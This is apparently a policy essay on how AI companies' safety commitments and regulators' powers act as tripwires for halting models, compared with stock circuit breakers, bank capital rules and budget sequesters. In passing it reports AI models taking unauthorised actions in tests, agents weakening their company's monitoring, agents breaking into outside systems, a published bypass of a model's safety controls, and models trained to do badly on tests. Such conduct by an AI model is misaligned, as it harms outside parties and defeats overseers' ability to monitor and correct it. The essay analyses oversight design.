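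Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The standard is meant to stop thieves from taking a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Before the amendment, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it covered. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

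Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. They were more likely to get one by bypassing its filters than by stealing it, and few employees could steal a model. This is reasonable, but according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), staff had disagreed about what the old standard required. Some thought that even skilled technical employees with authorised access should be unable to take the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. On that reading, Anthropic would probably have had to delay Opus 4 or break its policy. The amendment kept the threshold and the promise to pause, but changed what counted as being ready.

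### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are in the second list, including security strong enough to keep a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

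Anthropic unilaterally promises to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections and to begin publishing risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. The risk reports, due every three to six months, cover its public models and some that it uses only internally, and must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap goals and does not treat them as hard commitments. In October 2026, it announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one goal almost three months early. That goal required it to build an automated system that could find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward programme combined.

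The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and any plans to deploy or develop models that depend on it. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors create much the same danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees choose part of the board. Outside review is required when the trust requests it, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

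Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors and apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Must it delay a highly capable model? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
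| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Yes, until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to match it |
| One is close behind and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No |

The last row describes the most likely situation in a close race, and there the policy leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. The company says, though, that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

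Williams and Freund say the change moved Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors strengthen theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. This reverses the default, in the sense used for the War Powers Resolution, because Anthropic can now continue when nobody knows what its competitors are doing, where the old rule required it to halt.

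Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April it made explicit that it may pause whenever it sees fit, and gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. In May it revised its threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, has two changes that reduce scrutiny. At least 200 employees must now see the full risk report, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic also clarified that steady AI progress would not meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. This matters because the company's remaining promises to delay depend on that threshold, as does its duty to seek outside review when the trust hasn't asked for it.

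### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited the think tank RAND, which says protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

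Anthropic gives biology as an example of the ambiguity. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a well-funded laboratory trial didn't establish that the risk was high, and by the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but saying it wasn't sure persuaded nobody.

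Anthropic adds a fourth reason in the policy, and it has drawn the most attention. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. He argues that the old policy made honest assessment harder. Everyone there knew that declaring one of the higher thresholds crossed could force a unilateral pause and badly damage the company, with little benefit to the public. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but his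 account is first-hand evidence that people with a stake in the outcome feel pressure not to declare a threshold crossed.

The critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when the company would rather not stop, so a company that can drop the promise at that point hasn't promised anything. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said so. He concedes that people easily got the impression the company was binding itself, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

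The timing partly supports the critics. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic was still struggling to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating entry-level research. The rewrite removed that threshold and the affirmative case that crossing it would have required. In Anthropic's defence, its sabotage report on the model had already addressed some of what that case would have covered. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and thought waiting until the last moment would look worse.

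Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the rewrite but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last because they never thought a pause likely and see little value in a commitment that a company won't follow. But they also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports, and they point out that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They add that if the real problem is that competitors won't stop, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

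I'd put more weight than they do on a short pause, which is missing from their list of options. The argument about losing the race is strong against stopping for years, which Karnofsky thought the highest security standards would require, but much weaker against stopping for six weeks. Anthropic could have promised to halt for a fixed period after crossing a threshold, explain its evidence, and then decide in public whether to go on. That would have reduced the pressure to deny a crossing while still requiring some sacrifice.

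### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind of danger OpenAI tracks. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a "High" model before deploying it. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The April 2025 version has a guideline that comes close to a real tripwire, under which OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model.

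Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In September 2025, the company extended this review to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
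|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen at a threshold | Maintain existing protections and report on the risk; delay only in the cases above | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | A safety case before general release |
| Who decides whether that is enough | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body |
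| Does a competitor's conduct relax it? | Yes, in most cases | Yes, under conditions | Possibly |

At OpenAI, advisers recommend and leaders decide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

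All three companies therefore allow themselves to weaken their rules in response to what competitors do, and each judges for itself whether competitors have done it. If each company waits for the others to go first, they may all end up with rules no stricter than those of the least careful competitor. By contrast, a president is still bound by the 60-day clock even if another country's leader has ignored a similar law.

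### Has a framework ever stopped a model?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, a conclusion it had come to the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

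Eleven days later OpenAI went further and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)). By then it was also responding to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had involved a different model. On 1 September, OpenAI dropped its earlier hedging and said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It has since released Astra models to the public.

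This is the best evidence so far that a company will fire its own tripwire when the consequence is more burdensome than adding a set of filters. OpenAI acted before it was sure, and then made the finding that Anthropic had avoided making about Opus 4. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any leading company would slow down "by a significant amount" because of such a policy. A few weeks may not be a significant delay, but his prediction now looks less likely to be right.

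One reason for caution is that OpenAI spoke of slowing Astra's development, while its guideline for Critical models is to halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, and outsiders can't easily tell which it did. Another is that the company announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, just as its models were reaching the framework's highest threshold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that the length of such efforts will depend partly on market pressures. He also thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, a drawback of continuing that the simple model of a selfish company leaves out.

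Anthropic has held models back several times in 2026, but apparently never because its policy required it:

- **Spring.** The company withheld its most powerful model from the public on safety grounds, as The Next Web recounts. The main worry was hacking, for which the policy has no threshold. It still releases its top models in two forms, and only vetted users get the one with fewer restrictions.
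- **Summer.** Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). Incidents prompted this, not a threshold. In mid-August, it had maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards.
- **November.** Chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model.

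News reports disagree about what was delayed by the six-week delay announced with the November pause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says it was the model's release. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) says Anthropic pushed back the training of its next generation by at least six weeks. Both report that the delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called the decision proactive, and neither report links it to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

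Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which suggests that the company can financially afford a delay of this length. The rise doesn't show that investors like pauses, because it reflects only one morning's trading, when rumours about the company's research were also circulating.

The November pause also shows that a company can still stop without having promised to. But the rewrite of the policy left outsiders with no way to tell in advance when the company should stop, and no standard to hold it to if it doesn't.

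### Which authorities can stop a model

Most AI laws punish a company for failing to publish or report something, but very few let an official block the use of a dangerous model.

| Authority | Largest penalty | Can it stop a deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's attorney general, under the RAISE Act from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
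| The European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| The US Commerce Department, under export control law | Fines and prison | It did in June 2026, on a disputed legal basis |

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The version Governor Hochul agreed to has no such ban and is much closer to California's law.

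The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a general-purpose model, and require the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger, so the company isn't the only one that can declare one.

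The earlier invented example shows how much the size of the fine matters. That company would lose $2 billion by halting and would bear $25 billion of the cost of a disaster, so it halted only when the risk was above 8%. New York's maximum fine of $3 million would barely change that. Suppose instead that the company has a turnover of $40 billion and faces the full European fine of 3%, or $1.2 billion. It would now halt above

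(2 − 1.2) / 25 = 3.2%

That is still eight times the level at which society would want it to stop, but the fine has closed more than half of the gap. The calculation assumes that the Commission, which has had these powers for only four months, would act quickly and impose the maximum fine.

The United States has no AI statute that lets the federal government stop a model. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review of powerful models for up to 30 days before developers share them with other partners.

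On 10 June someone published a technique on X that was said to bypass the safety controls on Anthropic's newly launched Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026)). Anthropic couldn't easily sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models. Anthropic thought the technique had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities.

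Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government didn't publish the order. The fastest shutdown of a leading AI model on record involved no capability threshold and no published finding. It shows that an official can stop a deployment in two days. It is also a good reason to want a proper procedure, since an official with this much discretion could use it against a company for reasons that have little to do with safety.

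### The leaked Anthropic bill

Anthropic responded to the June order by saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's proposal for such a process, a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

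Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would have let evaluators work without a licence and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring a court order has real advantages after what happened in June, because a judge would hear both sides and the government would have to produce its evidence. But the word "imminent" could prevent a justified halt. In the invented example, a 1% chance of a $500 billion disaster is an expected loss of $5 billion, which easily justifies a $2 billion halt, yet a lawyer would struggle to persuade a judge that a disaster with a 1% chance of happening is imminent. The government would also depend on tests that can miss a dangerous ability, and much of the evidence would belong to the company.

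Delay is the other problem. If the model stays in use while the court decides, the company benefits from every week of argument, as presidents have. A better rule might let a regulator suspend a model for, say, 14 days on reasonable suspicion, and require a court's approval for anything longer. This would give the public some protection while the company waits for its hearing.

By 30 November Anthropic's position seemed to have moved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. CyberScoop reports that he suggested that a federal centre decide when a pause in training is warranted. He also wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could add to, and opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. In *On Dario’s Second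 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate".

Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The War Powers Resolution also has a 60-to-90-day period, but a president may already be fighting during it, and someone has to make him stop at the end. Under Amodei's proposal, the company couldn't start using the model this way until the wait was over, so delay would work against the company. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

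### Rewriting a rule and reinterpreting one

Presidents have never managed to repeal the War Powers Resolution, so they have reinterpreted it, which leaves the original text for their opponents to cite. Senator Collins could cite the 60-day limit in April 2026 because it was still the law, however the administration interpreted "hostilities." People can now cite Anthropic's promise to pause only as a past commitment.

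Rewriting a policy does have one advantage: everyone can see the change. Anthropic published its new policy with a list of changes and its reasons, and people began arguing about it the same day. Anyone can look up what the company now requires of itself. The administration still hasn't released its legal opinion on the boat strikes, so outsiders have to wait for another conflict to learn what counts as hostilities.

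California's law makes companies' safety rules somewhat more permanent. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes under the law or face a fine. It can still change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies have also begun to keep their legal commitments in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The attorney general may have no power to enforce those practices if they appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

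Delaying any change that weakens a company's policy by, say, 90 days would help more. The company could still tighten its policy at once. Anthropic's current policy lets a new version take effect on the day it is published. With a 90-day delay, the amendment of 14 May 2025 would not have applied until 12 August, and Anthropic would have had to launch Opus 4 under the old security standard, wait, or explain in public why it was doing neither.

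## Replacing the human decision with an automatic trigger

Every tripwire described so far can fail because someone has to decide that its condition is met. The obvious remedy is an automatic trigger, which acts on a date or a measured value. American stock exchanges have one that works well. The bank regulators' trigger fired too late to prevent losses, and Congress has repeatedly switched its own triggers off.

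### Halting the stock market

American exchanges stop all share trading when prices fall too far in one day. They measure the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes of trading.

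Circuit breakers halt stock trading without anyone having to judge whether investors are panicking. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains that an index company calculates the S&P 500 every second. A shared data system works out the three trigger levels each morning, checks every new index value against them, and sends a message to the exchanges when the index crosses one.

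The 7% halt fired four times in March 2020, as covid-19 spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Deepest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. On all four days the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities promptly, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The slowest part of the system still relied on people. CME, which runs the market in S&P 500 futures, heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped its own trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

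The working group concluded that the halts seemed to calm the market without doing harm. Its members were exchanges and trading firms reviewing their own rule, and prices might have steadied anyway. But the trigger almost certainly fired when it was supposed to.

The exchanges needed several attempts to find good thresholds for halting trading. After the crash of October 1987, they set halts for when the Dow Jones index fell 250 and 400 points, which were then about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by that October 350 points was only 4.5%. Both halts fired on 27 October and closed the market early, though the fall hardly justified it. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%, which proved too high. In the "flash crash"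 of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, and no market-wide halt fired. The present thresholds date from 2012.

A fixed limit on training computation becomes outdated in much the same way, so its drafters should set a date for revising it or define it relative to something that changes with the technology.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced its own circuit breaker at the start of 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it rose or fell by 7%.

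The rule closed the market on 4 January, the day it took effect, and again on 7 January. The second time, investors had 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). DW reported that the market reached the 7% limit one minute after reopening from the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified the market's swings.

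The most likely flaw was the small gap between the two limits. Investors who saw the market down 5% knew that a fall of two more percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, so they had a good reason to sell at once. Traders call this a magnet effect. Researchers disagree about whether it happened in China, and the American working group found no sign of it at 7% or 13% in March 2020. On 11 March, for example, the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% and then reversed before reaching 7%.

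The American rule had a similar flaw in 1997, when the two halts came at falls of about 4.5% and 7.2% and the second closed the market. The exchanges have since set the levels six or seven percentage points apart. Under China's rule, all four of the March 2020 halts would have become full-day closures. The market would also have closed on 13 March, when the S&P 500 rose by 9.3%, because the Chinese rule applied to rises as well as falls.

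An AI company could respond to a trigger in the same way as those investors. If it expects a certain test score to make a model unavailable for months, it has a reason to release the model just before the test.

### Closing banks before they fail

The closest precedent for an AI capability threshold comes from banking, where regulators also have to act on a danger they can't observe directly. In 1991 Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed 72 cases of supervision and found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. The GAO's *Bank Supervision* called for a "tripwire system" that would require prompt and forceful action. Congress passed one that year, called prompt corrective action.

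It depends on a bank's capital, roughly the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the categories. The table shows the main ratio, but two others can also put a bank in a lower category.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets, weighted by risk | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on some unstable kinds of deposit |
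| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Tougher restrictions |
| Critically undercapitalised | A narrower measure of capital is 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The 2008 financial crisis was the first serious test of these rules. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories, and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the government's deposit insurance fund money, although the rules were meant to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rules, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, which was not statistically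 significant.

The trigger fired late because capital is a lagging measure. A bank's capital falls only when it records losses, which happens after borrowers stop paying. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that later failed and 1% at healthy ones. Regulators also relied largely on the banks' own quarterly figures. Nearly half of the failures came after the bank had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, so only one or two quarterly reports could trigger the rule before the bank failed.

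Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a report by the central bank's inspector general, similarly found that regulators had applied the rules properly, but that the rules were less effective because they relied on capital and the downturn was so fast.

Regulators had noticed the danger much earlier. GAO looked at 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards and found that regulators had put 82.5% of them on watch lists within the two years before failure. For those banks, the median gap between listing and failure was 631 days. But regulators often took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days, and by the time the automatic rule forced action, it was usually too late.

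GAO proposed adding automatic triggers based on earlier signs of trouble. It built a statistical model that combined several of these signs, such as bad loans, earnings and how easily a bank could raise cash. For the banks that failed without tripping the capital rule, the model gave an average 20% chance of failure within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

Regulators considered the idea and did not adopt it. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, costing the fund an estimated $22.5 billion. GAO later pointed out that both had strong capital measures in 2022. According to GAO testimony, their supervisors had been raising concerns since 2018, but Signature's did not substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) asked Congress to require triggers based on something other than capital, but Congress had not acted by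 February 2026.

The rules still do some good. Regulators told GAO that they help state officials close a bank despite heavy pressure to wait, and that 90 days' notice gives possible buyers time to inspect it and bid more. They also said banks hold extra capital to avoid reaching the limits. If so, the trigger changes behaviour without firing, as defenders of the 60-day clock claim the clock does.

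### Automatic budget cuts

Congress has long set automatic triggers for itself. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a falling limit on the federal deficit, from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. From 1987, if forecasts showed the deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, the president had to order a sequester, a set of cuts across most programmes, with half the cuts coming from defence. One of the act's sponsors later said that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He wanted the threat of it to force a compromise.

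Even this trigger needed someone to produce the number. The act gave that job to the head of GAO, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that a legislative-branch official could not compel the president to act. Congress then gave the job to the president's own budget office. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes how officials could game the measurement. Because the forecast was a single snapshot taken in August, they could delay payments until after it, or sell assets to improve one year's figures without any lasting change.

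Congress also moved the targets. In 1987 it raised the limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and put off a balanced budget by two years. Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, followed what happened to each of the large cuts:

| Budget year | Cuts ordered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Took full effect |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | A budget deal replaced them after two months |
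| 1990 | $16.1 billion | A later law reduced them to about $4.6 billion |

In those three years the deficit still exceeded its limit by about $60 billion on average.

The Budget Control Act of 2011 used a harsher threat. A committee of both houses had to find savings, and if Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of them by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would begin a year later (Congressional Research Service). The committee failed, and although Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion, they began on 1 March 2013. This time the trigger fired, but the threat had still not produced the deal it was meant to force. Congress then raised the spending limits in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, and partly offset these increases by extending cuts to other programmes further into the future (Congressional Research Service, *The Budget Control Act*, 2019).

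In the most recent and bluntest example, Congress avoided automatic spending cuts by resetting the balance that triggers them. Under a 2010 law, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must order cuts if new legislation adds to the deficit over a session of Congress. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) shows that laws passed in 2025 left a debit of $529 billion a year on the official scorecard. Congress then passed a spending law with a clause that set the balance to zero, so OMB reported that it didn't need to order any cuts. The clause avoided cuts of up to $200 billion, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO*. Congress had already removed the $2 trillion cost of a 2021 pandemic relief law from the scorecard in the same way.

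In these cases Congress could simply change the law, so nobody had to argue about what "deficit" meant, the way presidents have argued about "hostilities". In 1973 Congress stopped the bombing of Cambodia through a spending bill that the government needed, and in 2025 it used another such bill to cancel its own trigger. An automatic trigger removes the person who decides whether the condition is met, but it doesn't bind anyone who can repeal the rule.

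### A coup that nobody declared

The American ban on aid after a coup shows how easily officials can evade a discretionary trigger. The clause, which dates from the 1980s, forbids direct aid to a government if a military coup has removed the country's elected leader. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sets no deadline or format for deciding whether a coup has happened.

On 3 July 2013 the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. Calling this a coup would have cut off $1.5 billion a year in American aid (Jahangiri and Aziz, *U.S. Foreign Aid and Morsi's Ouster*, 2013). The Obama administration reviewed whether it was a coup and announced that it would not say. A State Department spokeswoman said the law did not require a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest (briefing reproduced by Lawfare). Senator Bob Corker told reporters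 that perhaps "no determination will ever be made" (China Daily, *US does not plan decision on Egypt coup*, 2013).

Two years earlier, the same administration had needed a four-part legal argument to keep fighting in Libya after day 60, but in Egypt it didn't have to argue about the meaning of "coup". A company whose policy applies "if we determine" that a model has crossed a threshold could avoid applying the policy in the same way, by never finishing the determination.

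### What made the working trigger work

Of these rules, only the American circuit breaker has clearly worked, so any list of what makes a trigger succeed rests on a small sample, although the differences between the rules are large.

| Rule | Who measures, and how often | What happens when it fires | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| US circuit breaker | An index company, every second | A 15-minute halt, or a full day at 20% | Exchanges, with their regulator's approval |
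| China's circuit breaker | Automatic, during trading | A 15-minute halt, then a full day at 7% | The regulator, which did so within days |
| Bank capital rules | Largely the banks, every quarter | Restrictions, then closure | Congress |
| Budget cuts | The president's budget office, about once a year | Months or years of cuts | Congress, which does so often |
| Coup clause | Nobody in particular | Aid stops | The government, by not deciding |

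The index company has no trading position to protect and publishes its figure continuously, so nobody can delay the reading or argue about when to take it. A false alarm does little harm because the halt lasts only 15 minutes. Nobody lobbies to cancel such a short halt, but every group affected by $200 billion in budget cuts has a reason to lobby against them.

The American trigger fired on only five days between 1988 and 2021. The system runs tests four times a year, and each exchange has to join at least two of them. After March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange proposed to take part in all the tests and to help write a report with recommendations after every real halt, according to a 2022 notice from the SEC, the market's regulator. Practice seems to help. Traders in the working group said the first halt in March 2020 caused some confusion about how to place orders, which lessened once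 they had been through it.

### Three automatic triggers for AI

The three designs below apply these lessons to AI deployment. The day counts are illustrative. All three designs assume that the company runs the model on computers it owns or rents, because nobody can halt a model that anyone can download.

| Design | What it measures | Cost of a false alarm | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
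| Permission that lapses | Days since an outside evaluator last approved the model | A safe model goes offline because the evaluator is behind | Apply late, when so many customers depend on the model that refusal is unthinkable |
| Halt after an incident | Confirmed break-ins by the company's agents, and gaps in their activity logs | Customers lose the agents for three days | Log less, or classify break-ins as something else |
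| Halt that a named person can lift | Score on a fixed test that outsiders run | A day or two offline, until the person signs | Train the model to do badly on the test, or lift every halt with the same paragraph |

Permission to offer a model can be made to expire. For example, an evaluator could approve a model for 180 days, and the company would have to stop offering it on day 181 unless someone renewed the approval. This restores the default that Congress wanted in 1973, which is that the activity stops unless someone authorizes it to continue. The clock starts with the approval, so nobody has to decide whether a word like "hostilities" applies.

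The main risk is that renewal becomes a formality, as cancelling the budget trigger has become for Congress. The company should have to apply at least 60 days before the permission expires, and the evaluator should have to publish test results with each renewal. If a backlog makes the evaluator three weeks late, a company whose model earns $10 million a day loses $210 million through no fault of its own. The rule could allow one 30-day extension, but only if the evaluator causes the delay.

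If an agent breaks into an outside system, the company must suspend that agent's access to the internet and to other people's systems for 72 hours. Customers could still use the underlying model to answer questions. Both the company and the owner of the outside system should be able to report a break-in, since the owner has no reason to hide it. But a competitor might send in false reports, so the suspension should require a matching entry in the agent's log, which a third party would store.

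A missing log should also count as an incident. Otherwise the company or an agent could avoid halts by recording less. In October 2026 OpenAI described two agents that had weakened its monitoring. Under this rule, the gap in the record would have triggered a halt to both agents. The trigger still can't fire until someone detects the incident, so if nobody noticed the Medicare breach of June 2026 until September, the halt would also have come in September.

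Under an automatic halt, outside testers run the same set of difficult tasks on each new version of a model. If the score passes a level set in advance, the version goes offline until a named person lifts the halt and publishes the reasons within 48 hours. Details that would help an attacker can go to a regulator instead. The model stays offline if the company says nothing, whereas a president can keep fighting without ever mentioning the 60-day clock.

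Letting a named person lift an automatic halt keeps human judgement for the cases where the test is wrong. But someone who works for the company will tend to lift halts too readily, because the company bears only part of the harm. For the most dangerous abilities, the named person should therefore be an outsider. The testers should also publish how many halts occur and how many are lifted. If the same person has lifted 20 halts out of 20, either the trigger level is too low or that person is lifting halts without judging each case.

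### False alarms and missed dangers

A designer has to choose how sensitive the trigger should be. GAO described the same choice for banks, where a low trigger level catches most of the troubled ones but also forces healthy ones into costly and unnecessary measures.

Suppose, with invented figures, that companies release 100 models and two of them are dangerous. Each dangerous model that stays in use has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. If the trigger catches a dangerous model, the company fixes it. The total cost is then

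(safe models halted × cost of a halt) + (dangerous models missed × $5 billion)

The table compares a short halt that costs $50 million with a long one that costs $2 billion.

| Trigger level | Dangerous models missed, of 2 | Safe models halted, of 98 | Total cost with short halts | Total cost with long halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 95% of dangerous models, halts 20% of safe ones) | 0.1 | 19.6 | $1.5 billion | $39.7 billion |
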